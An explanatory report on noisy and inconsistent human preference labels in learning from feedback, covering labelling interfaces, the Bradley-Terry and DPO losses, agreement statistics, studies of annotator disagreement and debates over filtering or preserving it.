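# Noisy and Inconsistent Human Preference Labels: Annotator Disagreement, Time Pressure and Abstention in Learning from Feedback

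## How a preference label is collected and turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy can be a program that plays a video game or a language model that answers questions. It acts, receives a number that grades the result (the reward), and adjusts itself to get more reward. This requires a rule that turns behaviour into reward, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. However, people who can't define a good backflip or a helpful answer can usually still tell which of two attempts is better. Many methods start from such comparisons. An annotator compares two outputs, and the recorded judgment is called a preference label. A second network, the reward model, learns from many labels to score any output, and the policy trains on those scores.

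Two annotators often give different preference labels for the same comparison, one annotator can contradict their own earlier label, and some pairs leave an annotator unable to choose. How much this harms the trained system depends on how the labels are processed after they are collected.

### From two clips to a stored label

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the procedure later adopted in work on games, robots and language models. They trained policies on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the true reward. While the policy acted and learned from predicted rewards, the program sent pairs of clips of its behaviour to a person to compare and refitted the reward model to the answers. Labelling continued throughout training because an improving policy keeps reaching situations that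 earlier labels don't cover.

The same set-up also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but it produced a clumsier backflip.

Each clip lasted 1 to 2 seconds. The contractors who did most of the labelling read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, spending 3 to 5 seconds on the average query. The program trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and showed the contractors the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, rather than a random sample.

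*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the contractors' screen, which had four buttons. The table lists each button with the contractors' instructions for it and the pair of numbers recorded in the database. These numbers are the shares of the preference given to the left and right clips.

| Button | Arrow key | When to use it | Stored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left is better | left | better things happen in the left clip | (1, 0) |
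| Right is better | right | better things happen in the right clip | (0, 1) |
| It's a tie | up | both clips look about the same | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Can't tell | down | the clip makes no sense, or is hard to evaluate | nothing |

Christiano and colleagues print their instructions to contractors in an appendix. These set no deadline for an answer, and the only remark about pace is a tip that contractors could use the arrow keys to answer faster. Contractors were to judge only what they saw in the clip and ignore how the agent had got into that situation. For Atari, they first had to play the game themselves for five minutes.

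The robotics and Atari contractors received different instructions about answering "can't tell." Robotics contractors were told that the answer was normal, and that one task would produce a lot of them because the pendulum swings off the side of the screen. Atari contractors were discouraged from using it: "Try to minimize responding 'can't tell' unless you truly are confused." An Atari contractor with a mild doubt therefore had a reason to pick one of the clips anyway, and the database did not record the doubt.

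The convention of discarding pairs that annotators can't judge has lasted, though it changes which comparisons the reward model learns from. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), the annotator could answer "I can't tell", and the program then discarded the pair and drew another. Collecting 1,000 labels took 1,064 comparisons, so about 6% were discarded.

### Terms for conflicting and missing answers

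*PrefMoE* (2026), on reward learning for robots, gives an example in which four annotators compare the same pair of robot trajectories. One prefers the first, another prefers the second, a third calls them equal and a fourth gives no label. These differences can have several causes.

*Disagreement* means that different annotators give different labels to the same comparison. For example, two contractors watch the same clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and one picks the clip where it travels farther while the other picks the clip where it jumps higher. *Inconsistency* means that one annotator gives different labels to the same comparison. For example, a contractor picks the left clip, sees the same pair an hour later with the sides swapped, and picks the left clip again, which is the one they rejected the first time.

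*Indifference* means the annotator judges the two outputs equally good. For example, an annotator clicks "tie" when both pendulums have fallen over and hang the same way. *Incomparability* means the annotator cannot rank the outputs but does not find them equal either. This can happen when one reply to a worried patient is exact but cold, and the other is kind but leaves something out. Even if the first reply were slightly more exact, the annotator still could not rank them.

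*Abstention* means giving no ranking, for any reason. A contractor abstains by clicking "can't tell" when the pendulum is out of view, or by letting a timer run out. Annotators may abstain because they find the outputs incomparable or because they are confused, and the 2017 interface used one button for both. Many interfaces have no such button and require a *forced choice* between the two outputs. Indifference and incomparability are then recorded as ordinary preferences, and nobody can tell them from real ones by looking at a single label.

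Which of these count as errors depends on what the learner is trying to recover. *Label noise* is variation in the labels that does not reflect that target. The Hopper instructions put distance first and height second, so the contractor who rewarded the higher jump made a mistake. If the instructions had asked only for the more impressive clip, the two contractors would have had different tastes, and neither would have been wrong. Such differences are common with text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, acknowledges that its comparisons have no unambiguous right answer, especially where the two outputs are similar.

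Simulations can define these terms exactly because the experimenter knows the true reward. *RIME* (2024) lists several artificial annotators that researchers use in such simulations. The "equal" annotator returns (0.5, 0.5) whenever the two clips' true rewards differ by less than a threshold. The "mistake" annotator reverses the correct label with a fixed probability $\epsilon$, the *flip rate*. The "skip" annotator gives no answer when both clips earn too little reward. The human contractors abstained on pairs they could not follow, which were not necessarily pairs of low-reward clips.

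### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The reward model has to turn stored answers into scores, and for that it needs an assumption about how scores produce answers. Nearly all of this work uses the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. Let $R(A)$ be the reward of clip A, which in the 2017 set-up is the sum of the predicted rewards at each time step of the clip. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

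$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring A equal the reward of A minus the reward of B. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding 5 to every clip's reward changes no probability, which is why they shift the rewards to an average of zero before using them to train the policy.

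Training adjusts the reward model so that its probabilities fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison with stored label $(\mu_A, \mu_B)$ it is

$$\text{loss} = -\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) - \mu_B \log P(B \succ A).$$

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. If the annotator picks A, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the annotator picks B, it is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31. If the annotator marks a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.81, and training can lower it only by bringing the two totals closer together.

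The slope of the loss determines how strongly each answer changes the gap between the scores. Picking A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, picking B narrows it with a strength of 0.73, and a tie narrows it with a strength of 0.23. The unexpected answer, B, therefore has almost three times the effect of the expected one. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A and the rest pick B, the effects cancel and the scores stay the same.

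Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rate of conflicting answers indicates the size of the reward difference. A split of 73 to 27 implies a difference of 1, and a split of 99 to 1 implies a difference of about 4.6. A label from an annotator who never errs shows only which option has the higher reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that, with such an annotator, rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. The reward model can then learn the difference only if its training data happen to include pairs that link the values in between.

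The formula's weakness is that it can account for a split vote only by a small difference in reward between the two outputs. Careless answers on an easy pair can produce the same 73 to 27 split, and so can two groups of annotators with opposite tastes. Christiano and colleagues partly allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The score doesn't show which factors shaped it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a set of course slides, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone and length among these factors, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used.

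### The same labels in language models

For language models, annotators compare responses to the same prompt instead of clips. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors produced the training data, and for the comparisons each ranked between 4 and 9 responses at a time. A ranking of 9 responses gives 36 pairs, each used as a preference label, so a tired annotator who puts one response at the wrong end of the list reverses 8 labels at once. OpenAI trained the reward model on these pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. It then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

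Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from the same goal, high reward with a penalty for drift, and used the fact that its best solution has a known form. In that solution the reward of a response $y$ equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

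$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks differently from the label. Once the model has learned the right order, pairs with reversed labels get this extra weight. A reversed label affects the language model directly in DPO, whereas in RLHF it first has to distort the reward model.

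Both routes use the same labels and make the same assumption about them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, took the first route so that the reward would apply to the model's own new responses rather than a fixed set of existing pairs. It used an existing public reward model and collected no new labels. The largest systems also still use preference labels. For example, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the model's training text.

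### Human labels against synthetic ones

Games and simulators have a true reward, so Christiano and colleagues could measure how much human unreliability hurts learning. They replaced the contractors with a program that chose whichever clip had earned more reward. These synthetic labels contain no errors, at least by the standard of that reward.

On the robotics tasks, the comparison was between 700 human labels and 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic ones. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient, depending on the task, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did clearly better. The instructions for that task asked contractors to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to help it learn to walk.

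On Atari, the human-trained policies learned from 5,500 labels. In most games they did as well as, or slightly worse than, policies trained on the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as policies trained on 40% fewer. Human labels did better than synthetic ones in Enduro, a racing game. Contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, and the policy outperformed one trained by the same algorithm on the actual score. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, although synthetic labels eventually brought performance close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate.

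They suggest three causes for the general shortfall on Atari. Contractors may have made labelling errors. Different contractors working on the same run may have judged differently ("inconsistency" in the paper, "disagreement" in this report). Contractors also worked at an uneven rate, so labels could cluster in narrow parts of the game, because a burst of labelling covers only what the policy is doing at that time. The conference version by Christiano and colleagues reports the same results but does not list these causes.

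The paper tests none of the three explanations. Each of its human curves comes from a single training run, while the synthetic curves average five runs on the robotics tasks and three on Atari. Reinforcement learning results vary a good deal from run to run, so a single curve cannot show whether poor performance came from bad labels or chance. For two of the robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the paper's authors supplied the labels instead of contractors because time was short. The human curve on Hopper is irregular, which the paper attributes to one contractor who strayed from the labelling schedule.

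Ibarz and colleagues returned to the question a year later with the same four answers. They found that their annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of comparisons. Adding errors at those rates to synthetic labels had little effect on performance in most games but greatly reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge. They also found that the annotators wanted something other than the score, a cause missing from the earlier list. In Pong and Breakout, the human cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human punished deaths, which the score ignores, and the policy became passive. Such labels may accurately reflect the annotator's preference and still count as mistakes when judged by the game's score. The results with human labels again come from single runs.

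Later comparisons of human and synthetic labels repeat the training several times, and their results are mixed. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) collected 2,000 labelled pairs for each of five Atari tasks and reports that crowdsourced labels beat synthetic ones on all five, over three runs each. The margin is large on Breakout (33.5 against 3.0), but on Boxing and Enduro it is about two points, which is smaller than the variation between runs. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with synthetic ones on seven robotics datasets, over five runs. Nearly all of that gap comes from two datasets for a walking robot, one of which scored 90.8 with human labels and 108.1 with synthetic ones. The repeated runs appear to use the same set of human labels for each task, so they don't show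 how much the results would change with a different group of annotators.

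## Disagreement between annotators

Christiano and colleagues suspected that their contractors judged the same clips differently, but they did not measure how often. To measure disagreement, researchers need at least two people's labels for the same comparison and a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, since two people who click at random will still agree on some pairs.

### Measuring agreement

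Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two annotators give the same answer. In the invented example below, two annotators label the same 100 pairs of responses, choosing A, B or a tie for each pair.

| | Second annotator: A | Second annotator: tie | Second annotator: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: A | 32 | 8 | 5 | 45 |
| First annotator: tie | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| First annotator: B | 5 | 8 | 22 | 35 |
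| Total | 45 | 20 | 35 | 100 |

The two annotators give the same answer on 58 of the 100 pairs (32 + 4 + 22), so raw agreement is 58%. They prefer opposite responses on only 10 pairs. On the other 32, one annotator has a preference and the other calls a tie.

If the researchers remove the tie button and anyone who would have used it flips a coin instead, half of the 32 one-sided ties and half of the 4 shared ties become agreements. Raw agreement rises to 72%, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers who keep the button but leave out every pair with a tie get 54 out of 64, or 84%. If they count a tie as compatible with either preference, they get 90%. A raw agreement rate means little unless the reader knows which answers the annotators could give and how the researchers counted ties. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls a forced choice "strict preference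 annotation" and a choice with a tie option "weak preference annotation".

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. *WordNet-feelings* (2018), a study in which annotators sorted word meanings by type of feeling, gives the formula as

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)},$$

where $P(A)$ is the observed agreement and $P(E)$ the agreement expected by chance. To get $P(E)$, imagine that each annotator keeps their overall mix of answers but hands them out to the pairs at random. In the table this gives $0.45^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.35^2 = 0.365$, so kappa is $(0.58 - 0.365)/(1 - 0.365)$, or 0.34. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

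Plain kappa penalizes a tie against a preference as much as two opposite preferences. Studies of preference labels often use a quadratically weighted kappa instead, in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the answers. If A, tie and B are one step apart, a tie against a preference gets a quarter of the penalty for opposite preferences, and the kappa for the same table becomes 0.54. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly but is calculated as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can also handle more than two annotators and missing labels.

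Chance-corrected agreement scores such as kappa mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), annotators agreed on 95% of reviews on average, yet kappa indicated only moderate agreement because the categories were unbalanced. Preference studies that shuffle the order of the responses mostly avoid this problem for the labels A and B, but it can still affect rare answers such as "can't tell".

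Researchers also don't agree on how high kappa should be. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* quotes a scale on which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. *Semi-Automatic Acquisition of Domain-Specific Translation Lexicons* quotes a stricter rule of thumb, which allows only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8, so a kappa of 0.65 would be too low even for those, despite being substantial on the first scale.

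### How often annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual annotators' labels behind two public datasets that had previously been released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compare each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They can call a tie, and they mark each preference as slight or significant. The paper counts a pair as diverging if annotators prefer different responses, but leaves out pairs on which no one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores serves as the preference. Of its roughly 12,000 pairs, 24% diverge. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

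Annotators disagree strongly in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, where at least one annotator significantly prefers one response and at least one other significantly prefers the opposite response.

The 39% figure describes panels of four people. If every pair has a better response and each annotator independently picks it 90% of the time, two annotators will differ on 18% of pairs, but a panel of four will fail to be unanimous on 34%. A modest rate of mistakes could therefore produce a figure close to 39%, so the figure alone does not show that the annotators had different tastes.

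Agreement is no higher on older data. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read responses before choosing between them, reported an alpha of 0.25. The new labels matched the original ones 59% of the time. Bai and colleagues, whose 2022 dataset from Anthropic is among the most widely used, had reported 63% agreement with their own annotators. Guessing gives 50% agreement if both answers are about equally common.

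In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared highly educated internal staff, who had gone through several rounds of annotation training, with untrained external annotators hired from the general public. Both groups judged the same 209 pairs of responses, on topics such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could answer "better", "same" or "worse". They gave the same answer on 70% of the pairs and opposite answers on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other did not. When Yan and colleagues counted only "better" and "worse" judgments, consistency rose to 77% and the rate of opposite answers to 6.5%.

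The trained and untrained groups rarely contradicted each other outright. They mostly disagreed about whether there was a difference worth reporting. A forced choice would have turned those disagreements into a mixture of agreements and contradictions. The test gives no agreement figure within either group, so it can't show whether two trained annotators would have agreed more than 70% of the time.

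The main text of the same paper reports the 70% alongside 64% agreement between the trained annotators and an AI annotator based mainly on GPT-4. This comparison unfairly makes the AI labels look worse than the external ones, because the 64% comes from 85 pairs that the team picked with a focus on cases where the two human groups had disagreed. On those pairs, the AI annotator matched the external group only 44% of the time.

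*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) made a larger comparison of this kind for text coding, a related task in which people assign passages to categories. It compared crowd workers with the human coders of 14 papers, using 20 texts from each paper. The mean alpha with the coders was 0.199 for the crowd and 0.329 for a panel of language models. The panel came closer to the coders than the crowd did in 11 of the 14 papers.

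The highest published agreement figures come from datasets whose makers removed much of the disagreement before measuring it. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.465 for the first round of helpfulness scores. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers dropped annotators who consistently disagreed with the others and kept only the three closest scores out of up to five.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report agreement of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Their scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no tie. For each pair of responses, they keep the three labels closest to each other, and they discard the pair if those three are more than 2 points apart. If five annotators answer −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the three closest labels are 1, 2 and 2,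 which average 1.67 and round to 2. The dataset then records that the second response is better, with near-perfect agreement among three annotators, and leaves out the two who preferred the first. The 0.89 is therefore a poor measure of how often people disagree, though filtering labels this way may well be a good way to make training data.

The choice of responses also affects how often annotators disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 leading language models. If the two responses in a pair are similar, annotators who want something else cannot show it, so a low rate of disagreement does not necessarily mean that they have the same preferences. The paper argues that datasets built from such responses cannot capture how preferences vary, even along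 two of the best-known dimensions of difference in global values. Its own dataset of 233,319 comparisons uses responses generated to differ from one another.

### Why annotators prefer different responses

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to test the scheme. The table gives the percentage of diverging pairs with each cause. The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

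| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
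| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Annotators can disagree when a prompt is underspecified and has more than one reasonable reading. For example, when a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one response describes itself as a robust, scalable server, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Annotators can also disagree about response style. When a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. Refusals are another source of disagreement. When a user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one response declines and the other helps enthusiastically.

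The errors class covers mistakes in the responses. In one example, a user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and one response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. Annotators who don't know the mathematics may miss this, and those who notice a mistake may differ in how much they mind it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, with over 75% influenced by factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. This is the best evidence available on the question, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text of the responses rather than asking the annotators. Their scheme has no category for an annotator who misclicked or stopped reading halfway. If a tired annotator picks at random between a long and a short answer, a researcher looking for a reason may attribute the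 choice to length. The researchers agreed only moderately on which causes applied, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 for exact matches. The table shows what people could reasonably have disagreed about, so it probably understates carelessness.

### How reward models and automatic judges treat divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, once on the majority label for each pair and once on every individual label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. The gaps between the models' scores for the two responses were about as wide in pairs that divided annotators as in pairs where nobody opposed the majority. Ideally, the gaps would be narrower in divided pairs.

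Training on every label, rather than the majority label, made the model less confident in general. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator opposed the preferred response, the average probability it gave to that response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58. The model did not learn to recognise divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring how often the model's score gap was smaller for a strongly divided pair than for a pair with high agreement, where guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and the model trained on all labels scored 0.438. On HelpSteer2, they scored 0.482 and 0.489.

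Their alternative reward model predicts a mean and a variance for each response, so it can represent a response that some people love and others dislike. On MultiPref, it picked the preferred response about as often as the majority-label model (66.4% against 66.3%) and raised the detection score to 0.615. That score is better than guessing, but the model would still misclassify many pairs.

Developers also prompt language models to judge which of two responses is better. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of pairs with high agreement. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner in 57.3% of divided pairs and 64.6% of pairs with high agreement. Naming a winner on a divided pair can be reasonable, since a three-to-one vote has a majority, but it becomes a problem when the judge's own bias decides the result. On divided pairs where one response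 complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

Disagreement between annotators also affects how developers compare whole systems. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language-model judge. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the compliant response every time. In six more, a model asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and that response lost in five. These numbers are small, but a developer who chooses to have a model refuse or ask for clarification when users are divided would lose points on the benchmark.

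### Separating the item, the annotator and the task

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether some pairs are so hard to judge that people disagree about them however the question is put. They used 720 items from the Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Their 33 annotators were students on a graduate computer science course who had attended an hour of training. Two annotators labelled each item twice, in different formats. In the single format, they rated each response from 1 to 5 on its own. In the preference format, they chose between the two responses or answered "none", and said how large the difference was.

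Neither format produced clearly better agreement. In the preference format, the two annotators gave the same answer on 59% of items, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. When Dsouza and Kovatchev derived preferences from the single ratings, the figures were 54% and 0.38. They also counted "none" as compatible with either preference, which raised agreement to 81% in the preference format and 86% in the single format. The students therefore contradicted each other on 19% of items in the preference format, compared with 4.5% between the two groups in the test by Yan and colleagues. The items may explain part of the difference, because harmlessness is more a matter of opinion than whether a sum is correct.

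More surprisingly, the items that were ambiguous in one format were mostly not ambiguous in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two annotators' scores were at least 3 points apart. In the preference format, this means that they chose opposite responses and at least one of them thought the difference was large. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between the amounts of disagreement on each item in the two formats was only 0.2. Since the people and the items were the same, Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the individual item.

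That conclusion is probably too strong. With two annotators per item, disagreement on any one item is largely a matter of luck. Even if the public is evenly split over a pair, two random people will pick the same response half of the time, and the pair will then look easy. A divisive item could therefore easily count as ambiguous in one format and not in the other. An overlap of 0.25 is also higher than chance would give, since only about 10% of the single ratings and 13% of the preference labels were ambiguous. The items do matter to some extent, but measuring how much would take many more annotators per item.

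Changing the type of annotator had a larger effect. Dsouza and Kovatchev derived labels from several small language models by treating the response to which each model assigned the higher probability as its preference. Most pairs of models agreed strongly (kappa above 0.8), but the items they disagreed on barely overlapped with the items people disagreed on (overlap below 0.07). Using models of this size to find items that need a second human opinion would therefore have missed most of them.

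### What happens when annotators never confer

Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately asked for "quality" without defining it, to leave room for personal interpretation. Many labelling projects do the same without meaning to. For example, annotators told to pick the more helpful response have to decide for themselves whether a complete answer is more helpful than a short one, or how many small errors a friendly tone makes up for.

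Annotators who work separately have to decide for themselves questions such as whether to favour short answers or thorough ones. Suppose two annotators choose differently, and each applies their rule faithfully to hundreds of pairs. They will give opposite labels whenever length decides the choice. If that happens in 40% of pairs and they agree on 90% of the rest, their raw agreement is 54%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Yet both are careful and consistent with their own earlier labels. They could discover the problem in a minute's conversation, but nothing in the process gives them a reason to talk.

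Collecting more labels from the same two people averages out their random slips but does not remove disagreement caused by their different rules. The problem is worse when only one person labels each pair, as in the Anthropic dataset. The reward model then trains on labels made under both rules, and the data does not record which rule produced each label.

Differences of this kind can also arise between vendors. Wang and colleagues hired annotators for general, science and coding prompts through Scale AI, and annotators for prompts in other languages through Translated. Annotators from Scale AI mostly called one response "better", the middle of the three grades, while labels from Translated clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains its annotators, openly or not, to give firmer judgments. They also point out that the multilingual prompts may have been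 easier, which would make the responses more alike. Because the vendor and the type of prompt changed together, the data can't separate the two explanations.

Project leaders can settle some criteria in advance. Wang and colleagues told annotators to mark down responses in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments and followed established style. They did not test how much these instructions improved agreement.

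The closest thing to such a test is a study of a related task, evaluating translations. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark the errors in Japanese translations of English texts and score each translation from 0 to 100. Under the existing procedure, the translators had short guidelines and a slider with four reference points, such as 66 for "good". Under the new one, they had clearer guidelines, an interactive tutorial and a scale in steps of 5 with a description for each range. For example, a score between 65 and 80 meant the translation needed only light proofreading.

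The average difference between two translators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. The difference between one translator's repeated scores barely changed (5.9 and 5.5), as expected if the new material mainly brought different people's standards closer together. Scoring also took longer, at 167 seconds per passage compared with 151. The tutorial, guidelines and scale were changed together, so it isn't clear which of them reduced the disagreement.

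In a second experiment, Zouhar and colleagues showed translators several translations on one screen. The difference between translators fell from 20.0 points with one translation at a time to 17.0 with three. Preference labelling already has this advantage because annotators always see at least two responses together.

Better instructions removed about a sixth of the disagreement between professionals scoring translations. The effect may be different for people choosing between chatbot responses.

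### Error to remove or information to keep

A company could get almost perfect agreement by telling all its annotators to prefer the shorter response, but the labels would be useless for finding out what people like. Researchers therefore dispute whether they should try to eliminate disagreement.

The case for removing disagreement is clearest when a question has a right answer. If four annotators see that a proof is wrong and the fifth doesn't, a reward model that gives the proof partial credit helps nobody. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward models memorise such errors, and estimates that from a few percent to nearly 50% of labels in common public datasets are noisy. Readers should be cautious about the upper end of that range, because forced-choice labels with half of the answers reversed would be no better than coin flips. An estimate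 of noise also needs some standard for the correct label, and in matters of taste a label that departs from the standard may be unpopular rather than wrong.

Wang and colleagues discard pairs with large disagreement because it suggests that the task was too subjective or that some annotators missed something important. In support of this filtering, reward models trained on the remaining data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model identifies the better response, and beat the best earlier reward models by about 10 percentage points. But the new dataset also had harder prompts and more specialised annotators than its predecessors, so the improvement can't be attributed to filtering alone. A model can also ignore minority preferences without losing marks on a benchmark that has a single correct choice for each pair.

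Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that researchers should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake (the German word in the title means an end in itself). They accept that some labels are errors caused by sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface, and that better training and design can reduce these. The remaining disagreement reflects real differences in what people value, which a majority vote hides. They suggest that a system that has to give one answer could still keep a record of the dissent, as courts do by publishing dissenting opinions. They want dataset makers to release each annotator's labels and to recruit annotators the way survey researchers recruit respondents, so that the labels reflect the population the system will serve.

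Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that forced choices can make it look as if there is a single best answer. In one of their examples, the date of Malaysia's independence is 1957 if "Malaysia" means the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 if it means the present country, which also includes Sabah and Sarawak. In their study, 20 Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged each prompt's three responses and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each won majority approval. Keeping only the most popular response to each of those prompts would have discarded at least one other that a majority accepted.

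The study shows that people will often accept several responses when the interface lets them, which a forced choice would have hidden. It is weaker evidence that the approvals follow shared cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If approvals had been assigned at random at that rate, two or more responses would have reached a majority on about 80% of prompts, almost exactly the proportion observed. Chua and colleagues found that participants who accepted more responses were no less likely to match the majority, but a correlation across 20 people can't rule out much. Participants' written reasons better support the cultural interpretation, though the paper presents only a handful of examples.

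Others take a position in between. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that good methodology can minimise the noise in disagreement, and that the remaining disagreement should play a part in training and evaluation. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies a version of this by filtering out logically inconsistent labels and keeping disagreement about degree. For example, one annotator may rate two responses good and normal while another rates them good and bad, but both prefer the first response. The dispute is mainly about cases where annotators prefer opposite responses, as when two people want necklace advice of different lengths. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keeps these opposite preferences by training on the proportion of annotators who chose each response.

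*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility, which both camps tend to overlook, that some annotators may have no preference about a pair until asked, and then produce an answer on the spot. Such a label is neither a mistake about the annotator's preference nor a minority view that deserves protection, because the annotator had no preference beforehand.

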